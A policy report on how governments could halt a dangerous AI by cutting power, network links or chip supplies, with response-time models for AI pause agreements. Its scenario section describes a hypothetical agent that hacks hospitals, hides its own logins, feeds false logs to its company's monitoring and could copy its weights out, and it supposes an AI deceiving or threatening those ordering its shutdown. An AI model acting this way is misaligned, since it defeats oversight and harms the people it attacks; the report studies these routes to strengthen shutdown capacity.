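The largest switch came on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power after a fault on a single transmission line, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Wharton works for PJM, which runs the grid from Washington to Chicago. At 140 megawatts per 100,000 H100 chips, 3,800 megawatts would power about 2.7 million of them.

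These data centers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid without anyone ordering it, probably in response to the unstable voltage. According to PJM, sites using 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. The sudden drop in demand pushed the voltage up, and sites using another 1,099 megawatts then disconnected too. The computers still had power, as they would have if a utility had cut the connection on purpose.

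A government that disconnected many data centers at once would cause the same kind of sudden drop in demand. In February 2025 the grid operator had to act quickly to avoid potentially serious damage. In July 2026 the grid absorbed a bigger drop, about 3.8% of PJM's total demand by Utility Dive's figures, with no effect on its reliability. Disconnecting one campus should therefore be manageable. The government might have to disconnect a whole region's data centers in steps, which would take longer and give the last sites a warning.

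The Virginia data centers have also run on backup power for much longer. After a fire at a Loudoun County electrical substation in summer 2025, the data centers it served used backup power for several days, according to state officials cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*.

How long a site could run on its generators depends mainly on fuel. A diesel generator gets roughly four kilowatt-hours of electricity from a liter, so a 140-megawatt site would burn about 35,000 liters an hour, or one large tanker truck's load. If the site had two days' worth of fuel in its tanks, it would shut down after two days without deliveries, but with enough deliveries it could run until too many generators broke down.

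The operator could also make the fuel last longer by turning off most of the chips. With only a tenth of them running, the same two-day supply would last almost three weeks. That few chips would be poor for training a new model but might be enough to keep a finished one in use. So a government that wants to end the backup period has to stop the fuel trucks or send someone to turn off the generators.

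Officials may not know which sites are on backup power. Virginia's environmental agency doesn't require data centers to report when they run their generators, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*.

### Data centers with their own power plants

Some AI companies generate most of their electricity on site, usually with gas, to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. As of July 2026, the risk analysis firm Occam Edge had counted 12 projects that relied mainly on on-site power, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Axios also cites a broader count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centers, totaling about 90 gigawatts, that plan to generate at least some of their own power.

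If companies build all 12 projects, their 10.6 gigawatts could power about 7.6 million H100 chips, more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The energy investor Jigar Shah doubts that companies will build much of the planned off-grid capacity. But Vincent (2026) reports in *Power First* that speakers at a 2026 industry conference discussed on-site generation as permanent equipment instead of a backup.

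Disconnecting one of these sites from the grid would do little, because the gas turbines can run for as long as the pipeline delivers. But gas is much harder to store on site than diesel, so if the pipeline company closes its valve, the turbines stop once they have used up the gas left in the pipe. Any diesel backup then takes over. When the turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia were out of action for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel generators.

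Officials can hardly predict how long a particular site could keep running after a cutoff. Occam Edge, in *Dark Gigawatts*, proposes measuring how much computing a site can still deliver one minute, one hour, one day and five days after its largest turbine fails. Most of the data needed to calculate this is missing. At the Colossus site in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, the turbines are a temporary rental fleet, and public records don't show how much spare capacity the fleet has. Colossus 1 now also has a grid connection, so shutting it down would require cutting off both the turbines and the grid supply.

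### The Brown University white paper

The most detailed study of this kind of shutdown is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper that Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) published in October through Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They examine what American authorities could do about a loss of control. They exclude cases in which a person misuses an AI or an ordinary system fails, because the government can then order the system's owner to act.

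They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, since it is the least precise and the most expensive.

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Take it off the network voluntarily and cancel its logins | Developer, cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
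| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to cut the site's network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, the owner of the building | Many companies have to act, one missed connection can spoil the effort, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
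| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The sixth step matters only if the earlier ones have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways they could fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the AI is acting on its own. The AI might have turned the developer's own logins and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. These failures may be less unlikely than they sound, because a capable AI that wanted to stay on could try to cause all four, for example by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown.

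In the scenario, the AI is only moderately dangerous and runs in a place officials can identify. A mid-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a data center that also houses other companies' machines. Step 3 fails because the license gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new logins for itself through its company's billing account, so no full list of the logins exists and step 2 fails. It starts extracting money labeled as consulting fees and adapts faster than its victims' defenders. Throughout, it feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

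The white paper identifies five failure modes that could defeat an order to cut the power. One is the difficulty of finding where the agent physically runs. Another is on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost grid power. Much of the rest involves legal and institutional uncertainties. If the government decided tomorrow that it had to cut the power to an escaped AI, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

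Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly. Lawmakers didn't anticipate that something happening by itself inside a computing facility could require an immediate response to protect people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route if the companies involved won't act, and call a grid disconnection a weak backstop at best.

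*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is more optimistic, describing shutdown as relatively straightforward technically, provided the AI is confined to data centers. This is compatible with the paper by Colgan and colleagues, who attribute the difficulty mainly to the law and to finding the right building.

In the scenario, the data center's owner has no obvious reason to protect a tenant's agent that is robbing hospitals, so it might well shut the agent off itself once shown the evidence. Electricity law would matter only if the owner refused or couldn't act. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the model responsible without being ordered to. A company or government that regards the AI as its own best project is more likely to resist.

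Colgan and colleagues think current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and give too little attention to the practical problem of carrying out that decision. *The Law of Stop* supports this, since none of the legal instruments it surveyed, including proposals for new shutdown laws, mentions the power supply.

### Emergency orders that keep data centers running

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the US government an emergency power over electricity. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that the law lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission lines in a war or an emergency. The department has mostly used it to let power plants run at full capacity during heat waves and cold snaps.

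In January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, the department issued a new kind of order to PJM and the utility Duke Energy that could force data centers onto their diesel generators (Wittenberg, 2026, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*). It gave grid operators similar authority during summer heat waves (Spotlight PA, 2026) and again in October (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

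These orders are meant to leave more grid power for everyone else while the data centers keep running on backup power. They also put the need for power ahead of air pollution rules, which removes one of the legal limits on running diesel generators for a long time. Using such an order against a dangerous AI would only move it onto its backup supply. When the January orders came out, grid operators described the authority as a last resort and had not needed to ask any data center to switch.

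Authority to cut off data centers is patchier. PJM acknowledged in August that it couldn't do so alone and would need state governments to cooperate, according to Slashdot. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more of the burden in a power shortage, as Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*. Texas has gone further with a 2025 law that requires its regulators to set standards for disconnecting large users in grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*.

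The Texas law still requires a grid emergency, and a dangerous AI might appear when power is plentiful. The law could help anyway, because equipment and procedures built for shortages would also work for other purposes. Many grid operators don't have them yet. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that operators lack reliable ways to see and control what their largest customers are doing, even though single sites now exceed a gigawatt.

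### Would anyone wait for a judge?

One objection is that no president would wait for a legal dispute over utility rules to end while hospitals were failing. In an open emergency, police or soldiers could enter the building and turn off the generators, and the courts could deal with the consequences later.

Colgan and colleagues largely accept this. They write that legal and organizational obstacles "might be quickly disregarded" in a civilizational emergency, so they base their case on a threat serious enough to justify a shutdown but not so serious that officials would ignore the law.

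Recent events suggest that the government may get past the legal barriers even sooner. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order against it within hours, although the order's legal basis was disputed. In 2025 the Energy Department stretched section 202(c) to order the Campbell power plant in Michigan to stay open, although state and federal regulators had already found that the region didn't need it. An administration that declared an emergency there could probably declare one over an AI that was attacking utilities.

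But the recipients of both orders could easily comply. Anthropic only had to switch off its own models, and the owners of the Campbell plant only had to keep it running. A utility told to cut off a large customer would have to worry about being sued for breach of contract and about what else would lose power. It might ask for a court order just to protect itself.

Some of the other obstacles would remain even if everybody ignored the law. Officials would still have to find the right building and deal with its generators. An open emergency also requires visible harm, and by then the AI may have had weeks to spread. The objection is strongest for a single large site in a well-known location, where ignoring the law could reduce the delay to a few hours.

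### Why a finished model is harder to unplug

A large training run is easy to stop by cutting its power. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training campus can devote its power to a single synchronized job. Companies put the chips close together because they have to exchange results constantly, so cutting power to the campus stops the whole run.

Serving a model means running it after training so that people or other programs can use it. This takes few chips and little power. A server with eight H100s uses about 11 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as eight or nine American homes, and a small generator could supply it. Far more buildings can therefore run a finished model than could have trained it, and they are smaller and harder to notice. For this reason, Colgan and colleagues limited their study to places that serve models. Axios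 similarly wrote that strong AI systems run across many machines, so "there's no single plug to pull."

Copying a model can also be much faster than cutting its power. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of ten gigabits per second can send that in about 13 minutes. During two days on diesel, the site could send out more than 200 copies, one after another. So officials would need to cut the network connections, the fifth step on the ladder, before they cut the power.

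To do this, the agent would need access to the weights and somewhere else to run. Many agents have neither, because they send requests to a model on a company's servers and never hold a copy. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly set themselves up again elsewhere. They write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

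A power cut also affects everyone else in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computing. It also suggests unplugging individual chips or servers. Inspectors could check this with cameras, but someone would have to be inside the building to do the unplugging.

### Who controls the electricity?

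A host government has physical access to the fuel trucks and the building as well as the power lines, but its control over them varies by country. In the United States, private companies own much of the grid, and federal and state authorities both regulate it. In China, state-owned companies run the grid, so the leadership could order a disconnection without the delays the white paper describes.

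On June 18, 2021, the Chinese province of Sichuan told its power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines within two days. During China's wider crackdown that summer, the Bitcoin network's computing power fell by about half. It recovered by the end of the year, partly because miners had shipped their machines abroad. Even a very quick power cut may therefore delay an AI project by only months if its owners can move their hardware.

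Host governments may also want to protect an AI project's power supply, and a government that uses the AI in a war is unlikely to cut that supply. In June 2026 the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit over the gas turbines at one of the company's data centers. The Defense Department called the site critical to national security, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026).

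State officials can have more influence before a site opens. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied gas to Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI. The rejection may delay the project for years.

Foreign governments mostly control inputs that would take much longer to have an effect if withheld. Two of the three leading makers of large gas turbines, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, are German and Japanese, and the United States imports most of its large transformers. Withholding this equipment would slow the construction of new data centers. It would barely affect existing ones at first, because transformers last for decades and turbines can usually run for years between major overhauls.

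Cutting off fuel works faster, but only against countries that import it. The United States produces more natural gas than it uses, and China generates more than half of its electricity from coal, most of which it mines itself. A foreign fuel embargo would hardly affect an AI project in either country. Once local stocks ran down, it could affect one in Taiwan or Singapore, which import nearly all their gas.

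A foreign government can quickly cut the power to a project's data center if it is on that government's soil, as Malaysia could if a Chinese company rented chips there. That would remove only part of the project's computing power, and the company could move its most important work to China.

### Physical and legal binding times

An electricity cutoff binds when the AI stops running at the site. The physical binding time is how long this takes once somebody starts cutting the supply.

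| What stops | Who controls it | Time until an existing site stops running |
|---|---|---|
| All power inside the building, including generators | Data center operator, or officials on the site | Minutes |
| The grid connection and all fuel deliveries | Utilities and fuel companies, under orders from the host government | One day to about a week, or several weeks if most chips are off |
| The grid connection alone | Utility | No fixed limit while fuel arrives |
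| New turbines, transformers and spare parts | Manufacturers, many of them foreign | Probably years |

The range of a day to a week is a judgment. It is consistent with the several days that data centers in Loudoun County ran on backup power. But their operators could presumably order more diesel, so nobody learned how long the data centers could have run without new deliveries.

The legal binding time runs from the government's order until somebody has to carry it out. It lasts hours if the operator obeys, and lasted about nine in Anthropic's case.

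If the operator refuses and the government goes to court, an urgent case would plausibly take one to four weeks. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, but would first have to find a law that entitles the government to one, and the white paper suggests that finding such a law could be the hard part. If Congress or a state had to pass a new law, that would probably take months.

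If the operator cooperated, a host government could stop a known site on the day it gave the order. If the operator resisted, the government might need up to five weeks, four for the court and one for the site's diesel to run out. The wait would be shorter if officials acted first and defended themselves in court afterwards. In five weeks, an AI's time horizon would grow about 1.2-fold at the current doubling time of 4.3 months, or a little more than twofold if it doubled every month.

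## What do formal models of response time show?

Five weeks is quick or slow depending on how soon the AI will have advanced too far to stop. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki wrote the comparison as a bare inequality:

time between capability changes < time to respond

The left side is the usual time between significant changes to AI systems in use. The right side is the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If a company upgrades its AI every two months and regulators need six months to assess each upgrade, three more upgrades will have arrived by the time the first assessment is finished.

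Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this doesn't prove that safeguards are failing. Existing restrictions may already cover the new abilities, or the company may hold back an upgrade until the safeguards are ready. The inequality also leaves out the size of each change, so ten trivial upgrades count for more than one dangerous upgrade. And it doesn't show that AI is outgrowing people's ability to control it, because that would require measuring capability and control on the same scale, and no such scale exists.

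A cutoff also has a different deadline, the end of the response window, so it can take effect several upgrades late and still be useful. Finding that deadline requires a model of what the project can achieve by a given time.

### A secret advance during a pause

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models response time in an agreed pause like the one in Plan A. Two countries stop developing stronger AI, but the follower, which is six months behind the leader, secretly resumes its research. When the leader finds out, it restarts its own research. Nobody cuts off chips or electricity, so we have to adapt the model before applying it to a cutoff.

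The model measures capability on an index from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do the work of machine learning engineers. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress follows a growth law:

pace of progress = research productivity × √(computing power used for research)

Productivity rises tenfold as the capability index goes from 0 to 1, because better AI helps with research. The pace also depends on the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips only double it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, so the pace at any given level of capability doubles every year. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from 0 to 1, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the index and only three on the second.

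The follower advances in two ways:

follower's pace = own research + δ × gap

The follower's own research obeys the same growth law as the leader's, but at about 13% of the pace the leader would have at the same date and capability. The rest of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, δ, which is 10.6% in Gan's main example. At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured δ. Gan derived it by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

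### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

A country six months behind needs a year to catch up with a rival that has stopped advancing, because diffusion slows as the gap closes and there is less left to copy.

Suppose the follower's own research adds one unit of capability a month, the gap is 29.5 units, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. In the first month, diffusion adds about 3.9 units, so the follower gains about 4.9 in total. Diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks, so closing the gap takes longer than the six months it would take at the first month's pace. Once half the gap is gone, diffusion adds only about two units a month, and near the end almost all of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

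If own research proceeds at a constant pace, Gan shows that the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the pace of diffusion divided by the pace of own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 3.9, so T* is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or 12 months.

The leader keeps its lead if it restarts before then:

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

The implementation delay is the time the leader needs to restart its research. If the pause is due to end before the leader can respond, the leader restarts on schedule, and the time left in the pause replaces the two delays.

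### Why the window shrinks

The catch-up time gets shorter the longer the pause lasts, even while both countries fully obey it, because they keep adding chips although their AI doesn't improve. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has four times the computing power it had at the start, so its own research is twice as fast.

If the follower's own research covers two units a month instead of one, u falls from 3.9 to 1.95, and the simple formula's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research also speeds up while it is catching up, gives a similar time of 8.61 months.

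| Months into the pause when the cheating starts | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

An inspection standard that works when the countries sign the agreement can therefore fail later. Gan gives the example of a rule that inspectors must discover any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower will have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

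### What each country would pay for monitoring

So far the model only shows whether the leader can respond in time. Gan also asks whether both countries would want such an agreement, given what it costs to monitor. Each country's result depends on what both of them do:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
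| It keeps the pause while the other gets away with cheating | 0.6 |

Compared with keeping the pause, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds. If the other country catches it in time, both go back to racing and the cheater loses 1.5. Cheating therefore has no expected benefit once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

That chance depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other and how much time they have:

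chance of timely detection = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here m is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce while somebody is cheating, and w is the window in months. With a 12-month window, 32% requires an m of about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. A shorter window requires a proportionally higher m to reach the same 32%.

But monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost, they can afford an m of at most 0.056. This deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The catch-up time falls below that 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than the pause is worth.

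The last month in which the agreement can hold depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long the leader needs to restart:

| Monitoring cost | Immediate restart | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the assumed cost | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Assumed cost | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the assumed cost | Never holds | Never holds | Never holds |

The figure of 31.8 months is a limit of the calculation, because after that point the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

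At the assumed cost, each month of delay in restarting shortens the time the agreement can hold by about four months. Faster growth in computing power also shortens it. If chips double every three months instead of every six, the agreement can hold only until month 10.9.

Deterrence is a weak standard when an AI might cause a catastrophe. If the chance of getting caught is 32%, a country can expect no net gain from cheating, but one that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

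### A follower with as many chips as the leader

A follower that does most of its own research catches up much faster, because its progress doesn't slow as the gap closes. Gan tests a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. It needs 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 2.4 months one year in and 1.2 months two years in.

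Deterring a fast-growing AI project takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries will pay for. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and an agreement becomes possible, but only for a short time.

If both countries are equally advanced, the cheater takes the lead at once, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan instead asks how far ahead the cheater must get for its lead to be decisive. If it needs as much progress as a full-speed takeoff would make in its first 12 months, getting there takes 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, seven months if it starts a year later, and 3.9 months if it starts after two years. This version is closer to a cutoff aimed at a leading project, which has nobody to catch up with.

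### Replacing the restart with a cutoff

We adapt the model by replacing the leader's restart with a supply cutoff. The implementation delay then covers the government's decision, coordination with other suppliers, and the binding time, which here is the time until the project shuts down.

In an invented example, other countries need three months to detect the violation, and the cutoff takes effect six months later. This nine-month response is three months shorter than the catch-up time at the start of the pause. A year later, the same response arrives about 12 days too late, and after two years, more than three months too late.

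| Who breaks the pause | Window at the start | After one year | After two years | Last month in which nine months is quick enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main follower | 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | 10 |
| Follower with as many chips as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | Never |
| Equal rival, decisive after 12 months' worth of progress | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 6 |
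| Equal rival, decisive only after the whole 18-month takeoff | 18 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | 17 |

Foreign suppliers who want to shut a project down by withholding chips would probably need more than six months, because the installed chips can run for years. A host government that can cut the power would probably need less.

A cutoff that only stops new chips from arriving doesn't delay the follower much. In Gan's equations, holding the follower's computing power constant from the day it starts cheating raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. A year into the pause, the same freeze raises it from 8.6 months to about 10.4. Most of the follower's early progress comes from copying, which doesn't depend on its chips. Gan finds that halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months, almost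 as much as a complete and immediate freeze on the follower's chips.

A chip freeze would help more if it started at the same time as the pause. The follower's research would then be no faster in the second year than in the first. The catch-up time would therefore stay at about 15 months, and a nine-month response would still be quick enough.

Even a cutoff that arrives in time might not deter cheating. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the catch-up time has to cover both the 6.89-month critical window and the implementation delay. With a six-month delay, that comes to 12.9 months, slightly longer than the follower needs to catch up even at the start of the pause. The three months for detection are also ambitious, because finding a violation that quickly on average would take six times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for in Gan's example. These comparisons use the payoffs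 for a restart, but a cutoff might hurt the cheater more.

### What older inspection games add

Mathematicians have studied the detection part of this problem since the 1960s, mostly for arms control and nuclear safeguards. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources chooses when to inspect, and an operator chooses whether and when to break the rules. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) sort these games by the inspector's goal. In a "playing for time" game, the inspector tries to find a violation as early as possible. In a "critical time" game, the inspector must find it before a deadline or lose.

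Diamond's 1982 playing-for-time game shows how much one surprise inspection can achieve. Suppose a thorough check at the end of each year always finds a violation, and the inspector can make one extra visit during the year without the operator knowing about it. The inspector does best by visiting at a random moment in about the first seven and a half months. If the operator also plays as well as possible, the average time to detection is the length of the year divided by e, or 4.4 months. The follower with as many chips as the leader takes that long to catch up, so no time is left for the response.

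If the operator sees the inspectors come and go, it can wait until they have left. The inspector's best plan is then to space the visits evenly, and detection takes

length of the year ÷ (number of extra visits + 1)

One extra visit gives six months, and three give three months.

Real inspectors can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends Diamond's game to include both errors. A false alarm helps the operator by revealing that the year's only surprise visit is over, so the operator can break the rules at once. If the inspector misses a fifth of violations and has a one-in-ten chance of raising a false alarm when there is no violation, the average time to detection under their formula rises from 4.4 months to about 5.5.

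Critical-time games are closer to a cutoff because they have a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) models an inspector who makes an agreed number of visits and an operator who may break the rules once. The idea of a critical time comes from estimates of how long it takes to make a bomb, which underlie the IAEA's timeliness goals. Avenhaus and Krieger work through the smallest case, with two periods and one visit. If visits make no errors, the inspector should choose either period with equal probability. The operator then has a 50% chance of getting caught in time, and obeys the rules if the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating. If visits miss a fifth of violations, the penalty has to be at least one and a half times the gain to deter cheating.

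In these games the deadline stays the same, and play ends without a separate stage for the response. Gan adds the response and lets the deadline move. For the invented cutoff, which takes six months to have an effect, inspectors have the catch-up time minus six months to find the violation:

| Months into the pause | Time left for detection | Evenly spaced visits needed, besides the year-end check |
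|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 2 a year |
| 12 | 2.6 months | 4 a year |
| 24 | None | No number is enough |

After two years, even if inspectors discovered a violation on the first day, the cutoff would come about a week too late. The number of visits is based on the assumption that inspectors never miss anything and know where to look, which is harder to ensure for software than for nuclear material.

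Gan cites a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager of a race in which countries choose how much to invest in safety without necessarily knowing each other's capabilities. They use it to examine how the risk depends on this uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. Gan's model instead tracks how capabilities change from month to month, which is necessary for comparing those changes with a response time.

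### How far to trust the dates

The conclusion that the window shrinks is more reliable than any particular date, because the dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. Whatever the exact numbers, the catch-up time must fall as long as the follower does some research of its own and keeps gaining computing power.

The payoffs are the least certain of these inputs. Gan writes that there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and strategic control. In the main example, each country expects to hold half of the control after a contested race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and the last month in which the agreement can hold falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9.

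The 18-month takeoff, six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments rather than measurements, taken from a worked example by AI Futures Project. The length of the takeoff hardly matters here, since doubling it to 36 months only moves the last month from 18.9 to 19.1. This is because Gan readjusts the model so that the follower still needs 12 months to catch up at the start. The catch-up time matters much more, as the case of the follower with equal computing power shows.

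The threat to restart may not be believable either. The same scenario gives a full-speed race an 80% chance of catastrophe, but Gan uses a lower 40% in the payoffs. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race. Restarting becomes the better choice only after about six months of safety research during the pause, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A cutoff avoids this problem because it stops the violator without resuming a dangerous race, although governments may hesitate for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation.

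The model also treats the follower as having won once it overtakes the paused leader. In one of Gan's runs, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the pause ends after 36 months. The follower takes the lead, but then has nobody to copy from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts, retakes the lead and reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6.

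Being overtaken therefore decides the outcome only if the follower can do something irreversible with a temporary lead. If the winner is whoever reaches the top of the index first, the follower in the main example can't win by cheating, and a nine-month response would be quick enough even two years into the pause.

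## Which assumptions decide whether a cutoff comes in time?

The nine-month response was only an example. The delays estimated above add up to five to 51 months for a foreign chip cutoff and two weeks to 14 months for a domestic power cutoff.

| Delay | Foreign chip cutoff | Domestic power cutoff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 to 18 months | 2 weeks to 7 months | Lower limits inferred from smuggling cases and a reporting deadline; upper limits assumed |
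| Decision | 1 week to 6 months | 1 day to 6 months | One day measured once; one week inferred from the Cuban crisis; six months assumed |
| Coordination | 2 weeks to 15 months | Almost none | Measured in the American campaign against China, not in an AI emergency |
| Binding | 6 weeks to 12 months | Same day to 5 weeks | Inferred from installation times, court procedure and fuel use |
| Total | About 5 to 51 months | About 2 weeks to 14 months | |

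The chip figures are for a US-led coalition cutting off a project outside the United States. Against an American project, coordination alone would take four months to two years, if a coalition formed at all, and the total time would be about nine months to five years.

The two binding times also end at different points, the first when the shortage starts to slow the project's research and the second when the AI stops running at that site.

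### Adding up a sample response

Suppose supplier governments take six months to notice the danger, three to decide and six to coordinate, and the shortage takes another 12 to slow the project's research:

6 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 27 months

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles about 6.8 times during the response and grows roughly 100-fold. At the measured doubling time of 4.3 months, it grows 78-fold. All four delays in this sum are assumed values from within the ranges above.

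For a power cutoff, suppose the host government takes three months to notice, two to decide and one to overcome the operator's resistance, six months in total. The next table compares these sample responses, and the shortest and longest ones, with the three reference cases. "Over" means that all ten doublings of the takeoff happened before the cutoff had any effect.

| Response | Total delay | Present trend (time horizon) | 18-month takeoff (effective compute) | Fastest takeoff (effective compute) |
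|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, shortest | 5 months | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold | Over |
| Chips, sample | 27 months | 78-fold | Over | Over |
| Chips, longest | 51 months | About 3,700-fold | Over | Over |
| Power, shortest | 2 weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Power, sample | 6 months | 2.6-fold | 4.4-fold | Over |
| Power, longest | 14 months | 10-fold | 78-fold | Over |

The present trend has been measured, but nobody knows whether it will continue. The 18-month takeoff is inferred from uncertain estimates of how much progress research effort produces. The fastest takeoff, which lasts less than four months, assumes the top of that range and a doubled initial pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster at AI Futures Project gives a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks prevent any takeoff shorter than six months.

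The present trend doesn't set a deadline for a cutoff, so whether one comes in time depends on which ability governments fear. A model that starts with a time horizon of two working days would reach about seven working months after 78-fold growth. A cutoff at that point would be far too late if the danger begins at one month, but early enough if it begins at five years.

Errors in measuring today's models matter much less than differences in chip response. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress at the present trend, while the shortest and longest chip responses differ by almost four years.

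The longest total delays require every stage to go badly, which is more likely than it sounds because the same problem can slow several stages. If experts disagree about whether a project is dangerous, governments take longer to detect the danger, and ministers and allies have a reason to hesitate.

### Changing one delay at a time

The ten doublings in the 18-month takeoff take about 19 months, and the sample chip cutoff comes eight months after they end. Most single improvements wouldn't close that eight-month gap.

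| Change to the sample | Research starts to slow | Compared with the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 27 | 8 months late |
| Detection takes 3 months | Month 24 | 5 months late |
| Decision takes a week | Month 24 | 5 months late |
| Coordination takes 2 weeks | Month 21 or 22 | 3 months late |
| Coordination starts in month 3, during detection | Month 21 | 2 months late |
| Binding takes 6 weeks | Month 16 | 2 months early |
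| Response starts 13 months before the takeoff | Month 14 | 5 months early |

Overlapping the stages helps, but it can't remove the binding time. Even if officials detected the danger, decided to act and coordinated within the first six months, the cutoff would not take effect until month 18, when the project would have grown about 600-fold.

The project has some control over the binding time, because it can postpone the slowdown by moving chips from its customers to its research. A coalition that expects the slowdown in six weeks might therefore have to wait most of a year for it.

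The starting date matters most. Suppose an 18-month takeoff begins in December 2027. If governments had begun a 27-month response in November 2026, after METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, the cutoff would start to slow the project in February 2029, after about 70-fold growth. If they waited for the takeoff to begin, the cutoff would have no effect until March 2030, long after the thousandfold increase.

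Governments have no agreed signal for when to start a cutoff. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. AI companies' safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate.

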